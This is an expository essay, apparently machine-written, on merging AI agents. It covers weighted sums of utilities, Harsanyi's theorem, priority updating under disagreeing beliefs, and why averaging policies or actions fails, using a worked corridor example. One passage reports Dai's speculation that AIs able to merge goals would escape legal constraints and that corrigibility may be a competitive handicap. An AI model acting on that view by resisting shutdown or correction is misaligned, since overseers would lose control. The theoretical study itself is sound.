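# Why averaging two agents' weights or policies does not produce a compromise between their goals

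## Two agents, two goals, and the idea of merging them

Merging two AI agents means replacing them with a single agent that acts on behalf of both. The idea comes from speculation about how advanced AI systems with different goals might avoid fighting each other. The original proposal was to write down what each agent is trying to achieve, add the two goals together in agreed shares, and build a machine that pursues the total. With present-day AI systems, an engineer can instead average the choices that two agents make, or the numbers inside their neural networks, without finding out what either agent's goal is. The resulting agent will usually run, but in general it will not serve both goals.

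### Agents, policies and goals

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), includes an example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, which can illustrate nearly all the terms.

The *agent* is the part that learns and decides, and everything outside it is the environment. In Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, one example is a robot that collects cans. The agent is the part of the robot that chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to the charger. Sutton and Barto count the robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will.

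A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. When its battery is low, the robot might recharge with probability 0.9 and search with probability 0.1. Sutton and Barto point out in the book's *Introduction* that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

*Reward* is the score the agent receives at one step, and the *return* is the total over a whole run. In the can-collecting example, each can gives a reward of 1, and letting the battery run flat, so that somebody has to rescue the robot, gives a reward of −3. A morning with five cans and one rescue has a return of 2. Because chance affects what happens, the agent aims to maximise its expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

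Sutton and Barto insist that the reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Most of the difficulty in merging agents comes from the difference between the goal, which the reward specifies, and the method, which is the policy.

A *utility function* is a numerical score over outcomes whose expected value an agent's choices maximise. An agent might have a utility of 1 for every day on which the office is clear of cans by six o'clock and 0 for every other day; a policy that clears the office with probability 0.7 then has an expected utility of 0.7. Where the goal is simply to collect reward, the return is the utility. (Sutton and Barto offer it as a hypothesis, no more, that everything people mean by goals fits this mould.)

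*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which it defines as the expected utility of taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards. That value depends on what the agent expects to follow. If an agent playing a game comes to expect a different reply from its partner, it will rate the same move differently, even though its preferences over outcomes have not changed.

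Modern agents usually store their policy in a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called *network weights* or parameters, are set by training. A toy network for the robot might multiply the battery's charge (from 0 to 1) by −10, add 5, and convert the result into a probability of recharging with a standard S-shaped function. This robot recharges about 98% of the time at a charge of 0.1 and about 2% of the time at 0.9. Neither of its weights, −10 and 5, is the value of a can or the penalty for a rescue, and the same is true of the billions of weights in a large network.

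### Dai's proposal

The idea of merging agents through their goals goes back at least to July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai raised it on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but increase what economists call agency costs, which arise because the people who run a large firm do not always work for its owners' benefit.

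Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging looks much better for them. They could build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests to pursue, so the agency costs would not recur. The original AIs would need to check only once, during construction, that it will optimise what they agreed on. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running.

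A party's *priority* is the share its utility receives in such an average. (Economists more often call it a weight, but that word already has another meaning in machine learning.) Dai's message does not settle how the parties would agree on the priorities, which is a separate bargaining problem.

Dai conjectured from this argument that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, an AI that maximises a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same benefit if each adopted the common utility function and somebody trustworthy checked that they had. He noticed that this second method may stop working when only two groups remain, because nobody is left to do the checking.

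The blogger Scott Alexander later gave the idea its popular form in a passage quoted on the *value handshakes* page of the forum LessWrong. In it, humans build an AI that converts the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda build one that converts it into thumbtacks. Both AIs know that the human-built one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor can then use matter better suited to paperclips for paperclips without any trading, and a third party would face a united front.

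Even in the parable, mixing the goals is different from mixing the results. "A 60-40 mix" could mean priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 in a sum of utilities, or it could mean that 60% of the matter becomes paperclips. Suppose that each AI counts its own items and that a ton of matter yields as many paperclips as thumbtacks. A successor with priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 will then make only paperclips, because each paperclip adds 0.6 to its score and each thumbtack adds only 0.4.

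Dai had raised a related problem within two months of his first message, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). He considered one AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and another that scores 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half each. A merged AI that maximises the sum of the two scores will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the margin is tiny. If the odds are known beforehand, the AI with the worse odds has no reason to agree to the merger.

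A coin toss would suit both of them better. But an agent that maximises expected utility never rates a lottery above the best of its prizes, so the merged AI has no reason to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory. This looks too strong, because the two AIs can toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser of whichever utility function won. Dai's requirement that each side get close to a 50% chance also seems too strict. The fair comparison is with the side's chance of success without a merger, which could be much lower after a ruinous war.

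His other example is about beliefs. The July message had added that the merged AI would average the founders' priors (the probabilities they start from) as well as their utilities. Suppose that two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt at the combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so each tries. A merged AI with averaged beliefs gives each guess a probability of about 0.45, expects only 1.35 from trying it, and leaves the safe alone. (Even if each founder had put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, the figure would rise only to 1.5.) Both founders can foresee this, so both would refuse to merge because of the averaged beliefs, even though their goals don't conflict.

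More than a decade later, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) considered what would follow if AIs could merge easily. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans in a world of far more capable machines should care mostly about whether the machines are law-abiding, because machines that kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans would leave human property alone. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves, so trying to carry today's legal institutions into that world would probably be futile.

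The other conclusion is that if the ability to merge is a competitive advantage, a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive has to preserve that ability. Dai's example was corrigibility, which means allowing humans to shut an AI down or change how it works. A corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way, so it might lose out to rivals that can merge freely. Both conclusions assume that AIs will have utility functions that can be separated out and combined, and researchers dispute whether agents made of neural networks do.

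### Why averaging is tempting

Dai's recipe starts from two known utility functions. A trained network's utility function isn't known, so researchers have to estimate it from the network's behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) shows the usual procedure. The experimenters offer a language model many pairs of outcomes, record which it chooses, fit a score to each outcome so that the scores reproduce the choices, and test the scores on pairs they held back. They did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). The scores predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and outcome type. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had earlier found similar coherence in language models' preferences.

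This result counts against the view that such models have no stable preferences at all. But a ranking of countries or animals is far from a function that an optimiser could use to act in the world. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour.

A network's outputs are much easier to obtain. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score for every candidate, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the raw scores of the options on a menu as an index of utility and uses them to estimate the models' attitudes to risk. It also tests whether this interpretation is stable enough to use. Researchers can read the scores directly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the network weights, but can see only the choices of proprietary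 models.

Anyone who wants to merge two trained agents has direct access to their weights but not to their goals. The goals have to be estimated by experiment, and the estimate covers only the outcomes the experimenter thought to ask about. The weights are stored in a file, and running the file gives the policy. If the two networks have the same design, averaging their weights takes a few lines of code. It also seems intuitive that if one set of weights makes an agent pursue one goal and another set makes it pursue a different goal, the weights halfway between should make it pursue something halfway between.

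### The corridor

We can check that intuition with exact numbers in a small example. A corridor extends ten steps to the left and ten steps to the right of the start, and a run lasts ten steps. Agent A gets 1 if the run reaches the left end, and agent B gets 1 if it reaches the right end. The start also has a door. Going through it takes one step, ends the run, and gives each agent 0.8.

| What happens in the run | A's utility | B's utility |
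|---|---|---|
| Ten steps left | 1 | 0 |
| Ten steps right | 0 | 1 |
| Through the door at the start | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps, some left and some right | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the distances. A run has exactly enough steps to reach an end, so a single step away from that end puts it out of reach. Any reward comes on the final step, so return and utility are equal here.

On its own, A always goes left, because 1 is more than 0.8. B always goes right for the same reason, so neither uses the door. Both agents know the layout and agree on what every action does, so this example involves no differences of belief like those over the safe.

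Now A and B have to share one body, and somebody must choose its policy. A *compromise* between them, in the strict sense, is behaviour that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with a positive priority for each; the case for this standard is that such behaviour leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off. The candidates for producing it are these:

- Adding utilities: build an agent that maximises $p\,U_A + (1-p)\,U_B$, where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two utility functions and $p$ is A's priority.
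- One-off lottery: draw one of the two policies at the start and follow it to the end.
- Per-step mixing: draw afresh at every step which policy chooses the action, which amounts to averaging the two policies' probabilities in each situation.
- Averaging actions: where actions are numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, take the number halfway between the two agents' choices.
- Multiplying policies: multiply the two policies' probabilities for each action, each raised to its priority, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
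- Averaging weights: build a network whose every weight is the average of the corresponding weights of the two agents' networks.

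## Adding the two utility functions

In the corridor, an agent that maximises $p\,U_A + (1-p)\,U_B$ scores going left at $p$ and going right at $1-p$. The door scores $0.8p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8$ for any $p$, and wandering back and forth scores 0.

| A's priority $p$ | Left | Right | Door | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Right |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Door |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Door |
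| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Left |

The agent takes the door for every $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. At exactly 0.2 or 0.8 the door ties with one of the ends.

However many runs we record of A and B acting alone, all of them go left or right and none goes through the door. The summing agent finds the door because it uses how much each agent values every outcome, including outcomes that neither agent reaches alone. A method that uses only the two agents' behavior would need some other source of information to find the door.

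### Why a weighted sum

There are other ways to combine two numbers, such as multiplying them or taking the smaller one. The argument for a weighted sum starts from the modest assumption that the parties want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy makes one of them better off without making the other worse off.

We can plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The corridor has four basic points: (1, 0) for left, (0, 1) for right, (0.8, 0.8) for the door and (0, 0) for wandering. If the agent may also use one-off lotteries between these policies, it can reach the points in between. For example, going left with probability 1/4 and through the door with probability 3/4 gives A 0.85 and B 0.6. The achievable pairs therefore fill the four-sided figure with those corners. This figure is convex, meaning that it contains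 the straight line between any two of its points.

All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and points with a higher sum lie on a parallel line further up and to the right. As the line moves outward, the last point of the figure it touches has the highest sum. If both priorities are positive, this point is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better for one party and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

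The other direction needs lotteries. The pairs that would be better for both parties than a given Pareto-optimal point fill the quadrant above it and to its right, and none of them is achievable. The quadrant and the figure are both convex and do not overlap, so by a standard theorem of geometry some straight line separates them. This line passes through the chosen point and cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. It is therefore a line of constant weighted sum, with no negative priority. No achievable point lies beyond it, so it *supports* the figure at the chosen point. At the door, every line with $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 supports the figure there.

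*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves this for agents that act over many steps and remember everything they have observed. Its version allows a priority of zero, which can admit policies that are not Pareto optimal. An agent with $p = 1$ ignores B's utility, so if two routes to the left end were equally good for A and only one also benefited B, the agent might take the one that didn't. Requiring both priorities to be positive rules this out. In a problem with finitely many basic policies, like the corridor, positive priorities are also enough to reach every Pareto-optimal point.

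To see what the lotteries contribute, suppose the door gave each party only 0.4. Neither left nor right would be better than the door for both parties, yet no summing agent would use the door, because its weighted sum is 0.4 and the better of left and right scores the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is at least 0.5. The agent would be right to reject the door, because a fair coin toss between left and right gives each party 0.5 on average. But if the parties could not randomise, or did not trust each other to toss the coin fairly, the door might be a sensible bargain, and the agent would still not choose it under any priorities.

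The standard also doesn't require both agents to benefit. Going left maximises the weighted sum at $p = 0.9$, so it counts as a compromise in the strict sense, although B gets nothing from it. Maximising a weighted sum prevents waste, but whether the result is fair depends on the priorities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The supporting-line argument applies to one policy at a time. The founders of a merged agent want to give it a single utility function for all its choices, and they need a reason to think that this function should be a sum. The economist John Harsanyi provided one while studying how a person should judge what is good for society. His result, in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, carries over if we treat the merged agent as the society and the founders as its members.

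The theorem has three assumptions. Each founder's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the merged agent's. The third assumption, the Pareto condition, connects them: if every founder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent, and if no founder objects to a change and at least one welcomes it, the merged agent welcomes it too. It follows that the merged agent's utility function has the form

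$$U_M = a\,U_A + b\,U_B + c$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. The constant $c$ makes no difference to any choice.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the axioms. The agent can rank any two lotteries, and its rankings are not circular. If it prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not reverse the preference. If it ranks three lotteries as best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and another is worse.

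They then prove the theorem by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work in the corridor. Consider two lotteries:

- A fair coin decides between the door and a run that ends nowhere. Each party expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The run reaches the left end with probability 0.4, the right end with probability 0.4, and ends nowhere with probability 0.2. Each party again expects 0.4.

Both parties are indifferent between these lotteries, so the merged agent must be indifferent as well. It maximises expected utility, so if a run that ends nowhere has utility 0 for it, then

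$$0.5\,U_M(\text{door}) = 0.4\,U_M(\text{left}) + 0.4\,U_M(\text{right}).$$

Doubling both sides gives the door a utility of 0.8 times left plus 0.8 times right, which is the figure in the table. The addition follows from the rules of probability and the requirement that the merged agent be indifferent whenever both founders are, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the agent adds anything up.

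Someone who cares about equality for its own sake could reject that demand and prefer the coin, even though neither A nor B does. With the coin, A and B do well or badly together, while under the other lottery one wins only when the other gets nothing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this among the principled reasons for rejecting the Pareto condition. The objection is serious if the theorem is meant as a theory of the good society, but it has much less force against a deal between two agents that care only about their own ends of a corridor.

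The signs of $a$ and $b$ depend on the form of the Pareto condition, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged agent only has to be indifferent whenever both founders are, $a$ or $b$ may be negative. An agent that maximises $U_B - U_A$ meets this condition, but it works to keep A from its goal. Harsanyi noted that formally ruling out negative coefficients requires one more postulate. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ is also not always unique. If A and B wanted exactly the same thing, every pair of positive coefficients would produce the same behaviour. The ratio is fixed when each founder has a pair of lotteries between which only it has a preference, as A does with the left end and a run that ends nowhere.

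*A fungibility theorem* restates, for a single agent with several values, a result by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. Like the supporting-line argument, it recommends maximising the expectation of a linear combination. The title refers to trading one value against another.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supplies neither the priorities nor a common scale on which to apply them. A utility function represents an agent's choices among lotteries, and multiplying it by ten or adding a constant changes none of those choices. Suppose that A reports 10 for the left end and 8 for the door, instead of 1 and 0.8. A behaves exactly as before, but an agent with equal priorities now scores left at 5, the door at 4.4 and right at 0.5, so it goes left. No experiment on A's behaviour could show which scale is correct.

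Harsanyi acknowledged that even identical preferences leave the zero points and scales undetermined. He later proposed choosing the scales so that the coefficients are equal, but Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, also accepts that he established at most a weighted sum, not one with equal weights.

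A common fix is to rescale each party's utilities so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The corridor's utilities already have this form. But with this fix, the agent's choice can depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. If we add a trapdoor that A rates at −9 and B at 0, A's rescaled utilities are 0 for the trapdoor, 0.9 for missing the left end, 0.98 for the door and 1 for the left end. With equal priorities, the door now scores 0.89 and going right scores 0.95, so adding a trapdoor that the agent will never use makes it go right instead of choosing the door.

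Much of the philosophical dispute about the theorem is over whether utilities inferred from choices among lotteries measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to think they do. Two agents negotiating a merger don't need to resolve that dispute. They need the merged agent to respect their choices, and they can bargain over the ratio of $a$ to $b$ as they would over any other term of the deal.

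### Dividing a dollar

Bargaining over the priorities cannot guarantee a compromise when the edge of the achievable set is straight. Suppose A and B must divide a dollar, and each one's utility is the money it receives. If A gets $x$, the weighted sum is $px + (1-p)(1-x)$. At $p = 0.51$ the agent gives A the whole dollar, and at $p = 0.49$ it gives B all of it. At exactly 0.5 every division has the same score, so the agent has no more reason to split the dollar evenly than to give it all to A. The 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks became all paperclips for the same reason.

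In the plot, the achievable pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This is the only line that supports the set at the even split, and it also touches every other division. The parties could add a tie-breaking rule in favour of even splits, but it would apply only when their priorities are exactly equal ($p = 0.5$).

One proposed reply is to draw the priorities by lottery. The parties bargain over the odds, make a single draw, and build the agent with whatever priorities come up. A fair draw between $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ gives each party 50 cents on average, and a party in a stronger position could hold out for a 60% chance of the priorities that favour it. This extends the coin toss between paperclips and staples from whole goals to priorities. The loser gets nothing, so both parties have to commit before they know the result.

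The corridor's Pareto frontier also has straight edges, so a lottery over priorities is useful there too. Changing $p$ produces only three behaviours: left, door and right. If A's bargaining position entitles it to an expected 0.9, no single priority will provide that. A fair draw between $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.7$ will, because the agent then goes left half the time and through the door half the time, which gives A 0.9 and B 0.4. With a draw between 0.9 and 0.1, the agent would never go through the door. The lottery has to be over priorities whose best policies lie on the same edge.

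The difficulty disappears if the parties care less about each additional cent. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, for example, the edge of the set bulges outward, and the best division gives A the fraction $p^2 / (p^2 + (1-p)^2)$. Equal priorities produce an even split, and $p = 0.6$ gives A about 69 cents.

Both parties may even prefer an all-or-nothing division. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, and neither knows at the time of the merger which will take less matter to make. One of the two products, equally likely to be either, will yield three units per ton of matter, and the other will yield one. A merged agent that weights the two goals equally will turn a whole ton into whichever product yields more, so each party expects 1.5 units. If each were guaranteed half the matter instead, each would expect only 1.

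### When the founders disagree about the facts

In all these examples the parties agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell show what goes wrong when they do not. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before it divides it.

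With a fixed priority $p$ for Alice, giving her the whole cake scores $30p$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-p)$, and halving it scores 20. The robot halves the cake for any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3, and each owner gets 20. But the owners could also bet, with Alice taking the whole cake if it is red and Bob taking it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer the bet to half the cake. No robot with fixed priorities can give both of them 27.

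A robot that can do so has to choose its action by a different score:

$$p\,P_A(\text{seen})\,E_A[U_A] + (1-p)\,P_B(\text{seen})\,E_B[U_B]$$

Here $P_A(\text{seen})$ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs assigned to the robot's observations so far, given its actions, and $E_A[U_A]$ is the action's expected utility for Alice according to her beliefs. The terms for Bob work the same way. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some starting priorities. Under the rule, the robot shifts priority towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what it saw.

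If Alice and Bob start with equal priorities and the cake turns out to be red, the robot multiplies Alice's priority by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which after rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If each owner had been only 60% sure of the color, Alice's priority would have risen only to 0.6, and the robot would have halved the cake. The owners would want that too, since each would value the bet at 18 and half the cake at 20.

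The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, weighted by the starting priorities, to decide whether the world works as Alice believes and the robot serves her, or works as Bob believes and the robot serves him. The weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities equals the robot's expected utility in this imaginary problem. The best policy in that problem is to update on evidence about how the coin fell, and this updating is the shift in priorities. If the owners share beliefs, as A and B do in the corridor, no observation favours either side, so the priorities don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later built a simple agent on this rule and examined its behaviour in a simple environment.

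A robot built to Dai's recipe, with averaged priors as well as averaged utilities, would halve the cake at equal priorities, because it sees the colour before it acts and the colour does not affect its averaged utility. If it had to choose in advance between the bet and an even split, it would rate the bet at 15 and the split at 20, so it would refuse a bet that both founders want. The probability it gave to red would make no difference, because exactly one founder gets the whole cake under the bet whichever colour appears.

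No better averaging method would solve the problem in general. Mongin and Pivato present a theorem for agents whose probabilities may differ. If two parties have different utilities, and their preferences agree on at least one pair of options, then a merged agent with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can satisfy the Pareto condition only if the parties' beliefs are identical. In their proof sketch, with two possible states of the world, the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities has four terms, one for each party in each state, while an ordinary agent's expected utility has two. The four terms reduce to two if the parties share their probabilities, which gives Harsanyi's sum of utilities. They also reduce to two if the parties share their utilities, so when founders want the same thing and disagree only about the facts, the merged agent should average their priors.

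There is a good case against giving the founders the bet they want. The bet always produces a total utility of 30 and the even split always produces 40, so the bet is attractive only because at least one founder is badly wrong about the cake. If the true chance of red is 50%, each founder can expect 15 from the bet, against a certain 20 from the split. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference as their tastes. On that view, the founders should compare their evidence before they merge. Critch and Russell assume that the founders have already done so and still disagree, and that further discussion would not change this.

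A small difference in beliefs can be enough to make the agent give up the door. Suppose a lamp at the start of the corridor flashes red or green four times before the agent moves. Neither party cares about the lamp, but A expects each flash to be red with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After four red flashes, priorities that started equal have shifted to about 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B. This is past the boundary at 0.8, so the agent goes left. Each party expects, by its own beliefs, to gain about 0.005 from this arrangement. But after four reds, B gets nothing instead of the 0.8 it could have had, and so has good reason to want the agreement undone. Critch and Russell say that contracts of this kind require the parties to remain willing to honour them after the implicit bets have been settled.

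## Letting the two agents take turns choosing actions

An engineer who has the two agents' policies but not their utility functions can still combine them to control one body. The engineer can toss a coin once to choose an agent for the whole run (a one-off lottery), toss a coin before every step (per-step mixing), or average the two agents' actions. People may call any of these "averaging the policies", but they give very different results in the corridor.

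| How A and B share the body | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One-off lottery, fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per-step mixing, fair coin | 1/1024 | 1/1024 |
| Averaging the actions | 0 | 0 |
| For comparison: adding utilities, equal priorities | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a one-off lottery, half the runs go ten steps left and half go ten steps right, so each party gets a utility of 1 in half the runs. Biasing the lottery raises one party's expected utility and lowers the other's, but the total is always 1, compared with 1.6 at the door.

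If A always chooses left and B always chooses right, per-step mixing gets the body to the left end in time only when A wins all ten coin tosses. The probability of this is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1024, and it is the same for the right end. The other 1022 of the 1024 possible sequences reach neither end. If A and B strictly alternate instead, the body steps left and back again five times and finishes where it started.

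If we remove the deadline and let the run continue until the body reaches an end, each party's expected utility is again 0.5, but the run takes 100 steps on average instead of 10. This is because each fair step adds 1 to the expected squared distance from the start, and the run stops when the squared distance reaches 100. The body stands next to the door ten times on average, counting the start, but never goes through it.

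An agent's share of the steps can differ from its share of the results. If a coin that picks A 60% of the time is tossed once to decide who controls the whole run, A reaches its end in 60% of runs and B in 40%. If the coin is tossed at every step, with no deadline, A reaches its end first in 98.3% of runs and B in 1.7%, because B's chance of getting ten steps ahead is only $(0.4/0.6)^{10}$ times A's. When the coin is tossed at every step with the deadline, A reaches its end in 0.6% of runs and B in 0.01%.

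### Averaging the actions themselves

If left is −1 and right is +1, the average action is 0 and the body stands still. Giving A a 60% share makes the average −0.2, so the body covers a fifth of the distance to the left end before the deadline. With no deadline, it would reach the left end after 50 steps, and B would get nothing.

In some problems, the halfway action is exactly right. Suppose A wants a room at 18 degrees, B wants it at 22, and each loses the square of the difference. At 20 degrees, each loses 4. If they toss a coin between 18 and 22, each loses 0 or 16, an average of 8. An agent that adds the two utilities with equal priorities would also choose 20, and with unequal priorities it would choose the average of 18 and 22 weighted by those priorities. The halfway action works here because both parties lose little from a small deviation, and because their losses have the same shape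 and scale. If B lost twice the square of the difference, the agent with equal priorities would choose about 20.7 degrees, even though the preferred temperatures hadn't changed. In the corridor, averaging two good actions gives a bad one because the middle is the worst place for both parties.

Roboticists successfully combine the outputs of several policies by using training to determine how much each one contributes. In *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Johnson and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated four-legged robot separate policies for moving left, right, up and down. They used the reward for the new task to train another network to set how much of each policy to use, given the situation and the target. In a cross-shaped maze, the robot finished at 11% of its original distance from the target on average, compared with 78% for the best of three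 standard methods that learned the task from scratch.

This system varies the shares from one situation to the next and trains them toward a goal that the researchers supplied as a reward. Simply averaging A's and B's actions does neither. Even trained shares would not help with the door, because if neither policy ever chooses an action, no mixture of the two will choose it.

### Counting visits

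The lottery and per-step mixing both follow each agent half the time, but their results differ by a factor of 512. The difference is easiest to explain with an *occupancy measure*, a table that lists, for every situation and action, the expected number of times per run that the agent takes that action in that situation.

To get the expected return from the table, we multiply each entry by its reward and add up the products:

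$$\text{expected return} = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the entry for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking that action there. If the can-collecting robot picks up five cans and needs 0.2 rescues in an average run, its expected return is 5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 4.4. For runs without a fixed end, *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses a version of $d$ in which later steps count for less and the entries add up to 1. The return is then computed the same way, except for a constant factor.

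The formula is linear in $d$, so a table halfway between two others gives a return halfway between theirs. A one-off lottery produces such a table, because half the runs are A's and half are B's. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) defines this kind of mixture, in which the agent draws a policy at the first step and keeps it. In the paper, the mixture's visits are the weighted average of the original policies' visits.

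The table is not linear in the action probabilities, however. To be at the left end, the body must have gone left ten times, so the probabilities of ten separate choices are multiplied together. If we average after multiplying, we get the lottery, and if we average before multiplying, we get per-step mixing:

$$\frac{1^{10} + 0^{10}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \left(\frac{1+0}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

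*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that the value of an average policy is in general not the average of the policies' values. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example.

The problem does not depend on the agents having opposite goals. Picture a triangular board with one square at the top, two in the middle row and three at the bottom. A piece starts at the top and moves down twice, each time to the left or to the right. Two agents, C and D, both want it to finish in the centre of the bottom row. (Neither is very good at this, since the piece could get there every time.)

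| | First move goes left | Left middle square: go left | Right middle square: go right | Finishes in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Averaged probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

C never reaches the centre from the left middle square, and D never reaches it from the right middle square, but each agent seldom enters the square where it fails. Averaging their action probabilities gives both agents equal influence in every square, including the one where each plays badly. The averaged policy performs worse than either agent alone, even though they share a goal.

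If we tossed all the coins before the run and followed the list of results, instead of tossing one coin before each step, the body's behaviour would have exactly the same probabilities. So per-step mixing is also a one-off lottery, between 1024 fixed sequences of moves, only two of which are useful. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses this argument to prove that any policy that randomises at each step has the same occupancy measure as some one-off lottery between policies that don't randomise.

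### A mixing rule that reproduces the lottery

We can repair per-step mixing by changing the shares from one situation to the next. Suppose the engineer tosses a coin that favours A with probability $q$, hides the result and lets the winner control the whole run. An observer who sees the body in situation $s$ can work out the probability that A is in control. If $d_A(s)$ and $d_B(s)$ are the expected numbers of visits to $s$ under the two policies, Bayes' rule gives

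$$\lambda(s) = \frac{q\,d_A(s)}{q\,d_A(s) + (1-q)\,d_B(s)}.$$

The corrected rule uses this probability as A's share:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \lambda(s)\,\pi_A(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\lambda(s)\bigr)\,\pi_B(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_A(a \mid s)$ is the probability that A takes action $a$ in situation $s$.

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the rule by dividing one expected count by another. The lottery visits situation $s$ an expected $q\,d_A(s) + (1-q)\,d_B(s)$ times. It takes action $a$ there an expected $q\,d_A(s)\,\pi_A(a \mid s) + (1-q)\,d_B(s)\,\pi_B(a \mid s)$ times. Dividing the second count by the first gives the fraction of visits to $s$ on which the lottery takes $a$, which is the rule above.

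A policy built from these fractions visits each situation as often as the lottery does. Both start in the same place, and the policy takes each action in the same fraction of runs as the lottery. After one step, it has therefore reached each situation as often as the lottery has, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

In the corridor, A's share is one half at the start. It rises to 1 after a step to the left, because B never goes there, and falls to 0 after a step to the right. The policy therefore randomises only on the first step and then continues in the same direction, which gives each party 0.5.

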